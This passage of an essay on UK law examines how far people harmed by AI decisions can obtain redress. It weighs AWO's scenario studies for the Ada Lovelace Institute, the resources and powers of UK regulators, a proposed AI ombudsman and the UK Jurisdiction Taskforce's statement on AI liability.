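A hypothetical claimant works 20 hours a week and asks the chatbot whether she can claim Universal Credit. It tells her that she works too many hours, repeating a rule from an older benefit. She would have received £600 a month. Four months later an adviser corrects the mistake and she claims. By then she has lost £2,400 in benefit and paid £250 in interest on a loan. She has also fallen behind with her rent, lost her home and spent £1,500 on moving, which brings her total loss to £4,150.

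The claimant can appeal against a benefit decision, first by asking the DWP to reconsider it and then by going to an independent tribunal, which is free. But the DWP is right to pay her only from the date of her claim. The regulations allow Universal Credit to start up to one month earlier only for listed reasons, which include a failure of the official computer system that prevented an online claim, but not wrong advice from that system. The tribunal also has no power to compensate her for the advice.

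So she has to complain that the DWP gave her bad advice, and show that it did. The department runs a voluntary scheme for maladministration (mistakes and poor service by officials), through which it can make up lost benefit, reimburse costs that its mistake caused and add a modest sum for serious distress. The scheme is discretionary, so she has no right to a particular amount. AWO gave this as a reason for its "medium" rating, noting that the scheme may not fully cover consequential losses, the further costs that follow from the original mistake.

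Suppose the DWP accepts that the chatbot misled her and pays the £2,400 and the £250, but refuses the £1,500 because it decides that her rent arrears had other causes. She has used the route successfully but still bears more than a third of her loss. She can take the refusal to the Independent Case Examiner, who reviews complaints about the DWP, and then ask an MP to refer the complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates government departments.

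| Route | What it can decide | Power over payment |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Whether a financial firm treated a customer fairly | Binding on the firm if the customer accepts |
| Benefit appeal | Whether a DWP decision on entitlement was correct | Can award the correct benefit, but not damages for bad advice |
| DWP scheme | Whether maladministration caused a loss | Payment at the department's discretion |
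| Parliamentary Ombudsman | Whether maladministration caused an injustice | Can only recommend payment |

Departments usually follow the Parliamentary Ombudsman's recommendations, but they can refuse. In March 2024 the ombudsman found that the DWP had been too slow to tell many women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising, and recommended compensation. In December 2024 ministers announced that they would not pay. That case also concerned poor information from the DWP, and it went through every stage of the route AWO called practical.

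Courts offer a claimant more in some cases. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court ruled against the DWP's attempt to recover an overpayment of Universal Credit from a woman after officials had assured her she was entitled to the money. A court might treat a chatbot's assurance the same way, but the woman in the example was underpaid. She could try to sue for negligence, but that would be expensive, and the courts have been reluctant to hold that benefits officials owe claimants a duty of care.

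If a bank's chatbot had misled her and caused the same £4,150 loss, the Financial Ombudsman Service could order the bank to pay all of it, including the cost of moving if the ombudsman accepted that the bad advice had led to the move. The FCA could also ask the bank how many other customers had received the same answer and make it compensate them, but no regulator can do that to the DWP.

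## Does the verdict of uneven protection follow from three scenarios?

AWO generalised from its three scenarios, concluding that how well the law protects someone from an AI harm depends heavily on the sector in which it happens. Finance has a strong regulator and a free ombudsman, while people in other sectors rely far more on the ICO and the EHRC. In a passage that the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes, AWO said nobody could realistically expect those two to enforce the law "with a completeness that will reliably protect against AI harms". AWO thought they had too few powers, resources and sources of information, and had not always fully used the powers they had.

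### Can the ICO and EHRC fill the gaps?

Both regulators gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, and the EHRC agreed with AWO about resources. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, the minimum it then needed to perform its legal functions, and had not changed since. She described this as a 35% cut and said the EHRC had taken on extra duties over the same period. The budget is about 25p a year for each person in Great Britain. Ofcom, which regulates communications, told the same hearing that it had around 60 experts in AI and machine learning.

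Regulators have an interest in asking for more money, but MPs had reached a similar view before the 2024 election. Tech Monitor reports that the Commons science committee called the £10 million then on offer to help regulators deal with AI "clearly insufficient".

The regulators' evidence gives AWO less support on powers. William Malcolm of the ICO said it had the powers it needed, and Stephenson said the problem with discrimination was "less about powers" than capacity. The EHRC can demand the data behind a system it suspects of discriminating, but it cannot fine the company for the discrimination. Neither regulator can veto an AI product before launch. They may also have a reason to play down any lack of powers, since weak powers would strengthen the case for giving some of their work to a new AI regulator.

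The ICO's position has improved since 2023. Malcolm said the Data (Use and Access) Act would let the ICO compel witnesses and require technical reports on AI systems at the provider's expense. These powers should help with AWO's complaint about information, but only after the ICO has decided which system to investigate.

The ICO's enforcement record shows why that first step is difficult. It received almost 40,000 data protection complaints in the year to March 2024, yet it fines only a handful of organisations a year under the UK GDPR, mostly for poor security. In October 2025, for example, it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after hackers stole data about 6.6 million people. Employers don't have to report unfair rotas to the ICO, as organisations must with serious data breaches.

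The ICO has other tools besides fines. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Later that year it published the results of audits of AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. These are examples of a regulator preventing harm at work. But the Serco staff could see the scanners, and the law is strictest when organisations use biometric data to identify people. A score used to rank workers for shifts is harder for them to notice and easier for their employer to justify.

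The EHRC's main example was an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces. The driver struggled to find any way to complain other than going to court, and she said he could not have afforded the case without the EHRC's support. This suggests that AWO's "impractical" rating for workers was fairer than it looks given that tribunal claims are free, even for someone with a recognisable discrimination claim. It also shows that the EHRC can help people use their legal rights, though its budget limits this help to a few people.

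AWO was right about resources and largely right about information, but its claim about powers is weaker, especially now. AWO also set a demanding standard. Few regulators enforce the law with "completeness", and AWO gave even the FCA only a "medium" chance of preventing harm.

### From AWO's findings to the Institute's proposals

AWO's findings describe what the law does. The Institute made the recommendations, drawing also on other evidence, such as a survey in which 59% of people said clear procedures for appealing to a human would make them more comfortable with AI. Its first four recommendations respond to the problems in AWO's table, but none follows from the ratings alone.

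| The Institute's proposal | Finding that best supports it | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink parts of the 2023 Data Bill | All three scenarios rely on data protection law | Gaps that existed before the Bill |
| Review the UK GDPR and Equality Act, and add rights where necessary | Some harms give nobody a claim | Whether people can prove a claim and afford to bring it |
| Publish one statement of people's rights | People struggle to discover and prove harm | AI systems that people don't know about |
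| Explore an AI ombudsman | Enforcement is practical where a free complaints route exists | Harms that nobody notices |

The ombudsman is the most ambitious of the four. The Institute proposed a pilot for people in sectors with no formal complaints scheme. The ombudsman would help resolve their complaints or send them to the right regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. The Institute thought this would be a modest investment that could "dramatically improve" redress.

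How much the ombudsman improved redress would depend on details that the Institute left open. If it could order whatever was fair, as the Financial Ombudsman Service can, then Marcus, the warehouse worker who lost shifts because his phone was slow, might get compensation. If it could only apply existing law, he would have a cheaper way to pursue the same weak claim. If it could only make recommendations, his employer could ignore them.

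The Institute also wanted the ombudsman to have a mandate to "represent the individual". An ombudsman normally decides between two sides, and employers would have good reason to object to binding decisions from a body that represented the person complaining. The Institute would probably have to choose between an impartial ombudsman and an advocate.

### What three chosen cases can prove

Two cases with different results are enough to prove that the law protects people unevenly from AI harms, and AWO's scenarios include such cases. They also prove that a gap exists, which takes only one good example, because Marcus loses a quarter of his income to an arbitrary score and has no realistic claim.

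The three scenarios can't show how common the gaps are, because the Institute chose them rather than sampling from the ways organisations use AI. It picked both closely and loosely regulated areas, so some contrast was likely. Healthcare, which Stephenson described as well regulated, might have produced a more favourable result.

The scenarios also differ in ways other than sector, so it is hard to be sure that the sector causes the difference in protection. One involves pay, another the price of a loan and the third bad advice, and each uses a different kind of AI. A better comparison would keep the tool the same. Suppose an employer used the mortgage lender's stress-detecting voice software in job interviews. A rejected candidate would have the same data protection and equality rights as the borrower, but no FCA rules or ombudsman to rely on. That supports AWO's view that the sector matters.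 But protection can also vary within a sector, since most of the FCA's mortgage rules do not apply to ordinary buy-to-let loans.

AWO also didn't follow any real claims to see whether its predictions came true. To measure the gap, researchers would have to follow a large group of people affected by AI decisions and count how many found out, complained and received anything. The Uber Eats case is useful because it is real, but the driver had the EHRC's support, so it can't show what usually happens.

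Other work at least identifies the same obstacles. Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) argued that people cannot consider challenging a decision if they do not know AI played a part in it. The academic article *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* breaks redress into steps and examines what can go wrong at each.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and said its gaps would leave some people without redress. The committee drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, a much broader base of evidence than AWO's three scenarios. But its conclusion is not wholly independent of AWO's, because its witnesses included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Ravi Naik, AWO's legal director.

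### When the data is about somebody else

In AWO's employment and mortgage scenarios, the AI system uses data about the person it harms. An organisation can also harm someone by using data about other people, for example when it decides where to send police officers, raises rail fares at busy times or moderates online posts.

This kind of harm is a harder test for UK law because data protection rights mostly belong to the person whom the data describes. Suppose software uses old crime reports to send more police to one estate. A teenager whom officers repeatedly stop there may not appear in those reports. If he doesn't, he has no right to a copy of the data, and he can't use the safeguards for automated decisions if the software has only chosen an area to patrol. The UK GDPR offers compensation to "any person" harmed by a breach, which might include him, but he would have to prove the breach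 without the usual right to see the evidence.

Someone affected by police use of AI has some protection, because the police must comply with the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty, whatever data they use. A rail passenger who pays a surge price because other people are booking has less protection. The Equality Act may help if the pricing puts a group such as disabled passengers at a particular disadvantage, but not if it simply charges everyone too much. Someone who never sees a post that moderation software wrongly removed may not know there is anything to complain about.

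These examples suggest that AWO's scenarios may have made the law look better than it is. Data protection law gave the shift worker and the mortgage applicant some rights, even where it gave them no effective remedy. People affected by decisions based on other people's data can lose most of those rights.

### AI assistants in 2025

The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned AWO again for *The Regulation of Delegation*, which MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) dates to 1 December 2025. According to AWO, the lawyers Lawrence-Archer and Lucie Audibert carried out the analysis. The analysis covered "Advanced AI Assistants", conversational systems that are built on foundation models, adapt to their users and can take on roles such as therapist or lawyer.

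The Institute's researcher Julia Smakman described the four scenarios, as Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, explained them:

- A wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse and does not direct them to professional help.
- A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are not in the user's best financial interests.
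- An assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and the user loses income or entitlements.
- A companion gradually reinforces one ideology until the user's political views become more intolerant.

The verdict was harsher than in 2023. MLex quotes the study as finding "no meaningful protection", and Smakman wrote that it was difficult to find an effective legal route to redress in any of the four scenarios.

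She gave several reasons. Some strong rules apply only above a threshold. For example, UK law treats an assistant as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company can probably avoid those rules by selling it for "wellbeing". Data rights let users find out in general terms how a company handles their data, but not how the assistant behaved in their case. To win in court, a user may have to show that the developer fell below the expected standard of care, and that standard is unclear for such a new product. A user who trusted the assistant too much may also have a weaker claim, because courts can expect people to take opportunities to limit their losses.

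Finance had the best protection in 2023, but this time being in a well-regulated sector did not protect the user in the financial scenario. A mortgage lender needs the FCA's authorisation, so its customers can take complaints to the ombudsman. The provider of a general-purpose assistant may not need authorisation merely because people ask the assistant about money, and the ombudsman generally can't deal with complaints about unauthorised firms. The 2023 verdict therefore needs the qualification that a strong regulator helps only if its rules cover the company that caused the harm.

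The method had not changed much. The same Institute chose hypothetical cases, the same firm applied the law to them, and Lawrence-Archer worked on the analysis. Smakman says the Institute chose realistic scenarios that involved vulnerable users or effects on society as a whole. That is sensible for finding serious gaps, but it makes the study even less suitable for estimating how often assistant users lack protection. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes the study's warning that without urgent action the public "will remain exposed to these harms". AWO said the Institute planned to recommend reforms later.

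### The case for relying on existing law

The government has continued to argue that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. In AWO's scenarios, the mortgage applicant was best protected because a sector regulator already existed, which gives this view some support. A mortgage regulator is also better placed to judge an AI mortgage tool than a regulator that knows only AI. The Commons science committee backed the government's general approach but criticised the funding.

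The regulators largely agree. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), and the three at the February hearing preferred better coordination to a single super-regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the question was whether AI resembled electricity, which many sectors use under their own rules, or medicines, which have their own regulator.

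This is a good argument against replacing the FCA, but it does little for a shift worker, who has no equivalent regulator. Stephenson herself named social security as an area that might need additional regulation. The Joint Committee went further in September 2026 and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government's response was due by 14 November, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) said on 1 December that none had appeared.

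A more direct challenge to AWO comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It published its final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded English law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime for AI.

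The Taskforce reasons that because an AI system is not a legal person, a claimant must look for a responsible person or company. Courts can then apply familiar rules on contracts, negligence, defective products and false statements. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) explains that a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because its chatbot produced it, although developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

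Most of this is compatible with AWO's 2023 findings. Private law concerns claims between people and organisations, so the statement bears mainly on AWO's fourth question, whether someone has a legal right to redress. AWO rated this "medium" or "good" in every scenario. Its lowest ratings were for regulators, proof and, in the worker's case, practical enforcement. The Taskforce also treats the difficulty of proof as part of what makes AI distinctive, since CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the draft's definition of AI included "opacity of reasoning".

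Flexible private law also does not close every gap in legal rights. Negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses such as Marcus's missing shifts. The DWP claimant would also find it hard to sue for negligence, whether her advice came from a person or a chatbot.

The Taskforce and AWO disagree more about AI assistants. AWO's 2025 analysis counts an unclear standard of care as a gap in protection, while the Taskforce expects courts to work out the standard from existing principles. Both could be right, since judges can settle the question once somebody brings a suitable case. But the Taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind the courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Law Society's vice president supported the statement, but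 says the statement also identified uncertainties that need the government's attention.

Somebody therefore has to pay for the first cases. A company that loses £5 million because of a faulty AI system can afford to test the law. A benefits claimant who loses £4,150 after bad advice would risk spending more than that on lawyers, with no precedent for judging her chances of winning.
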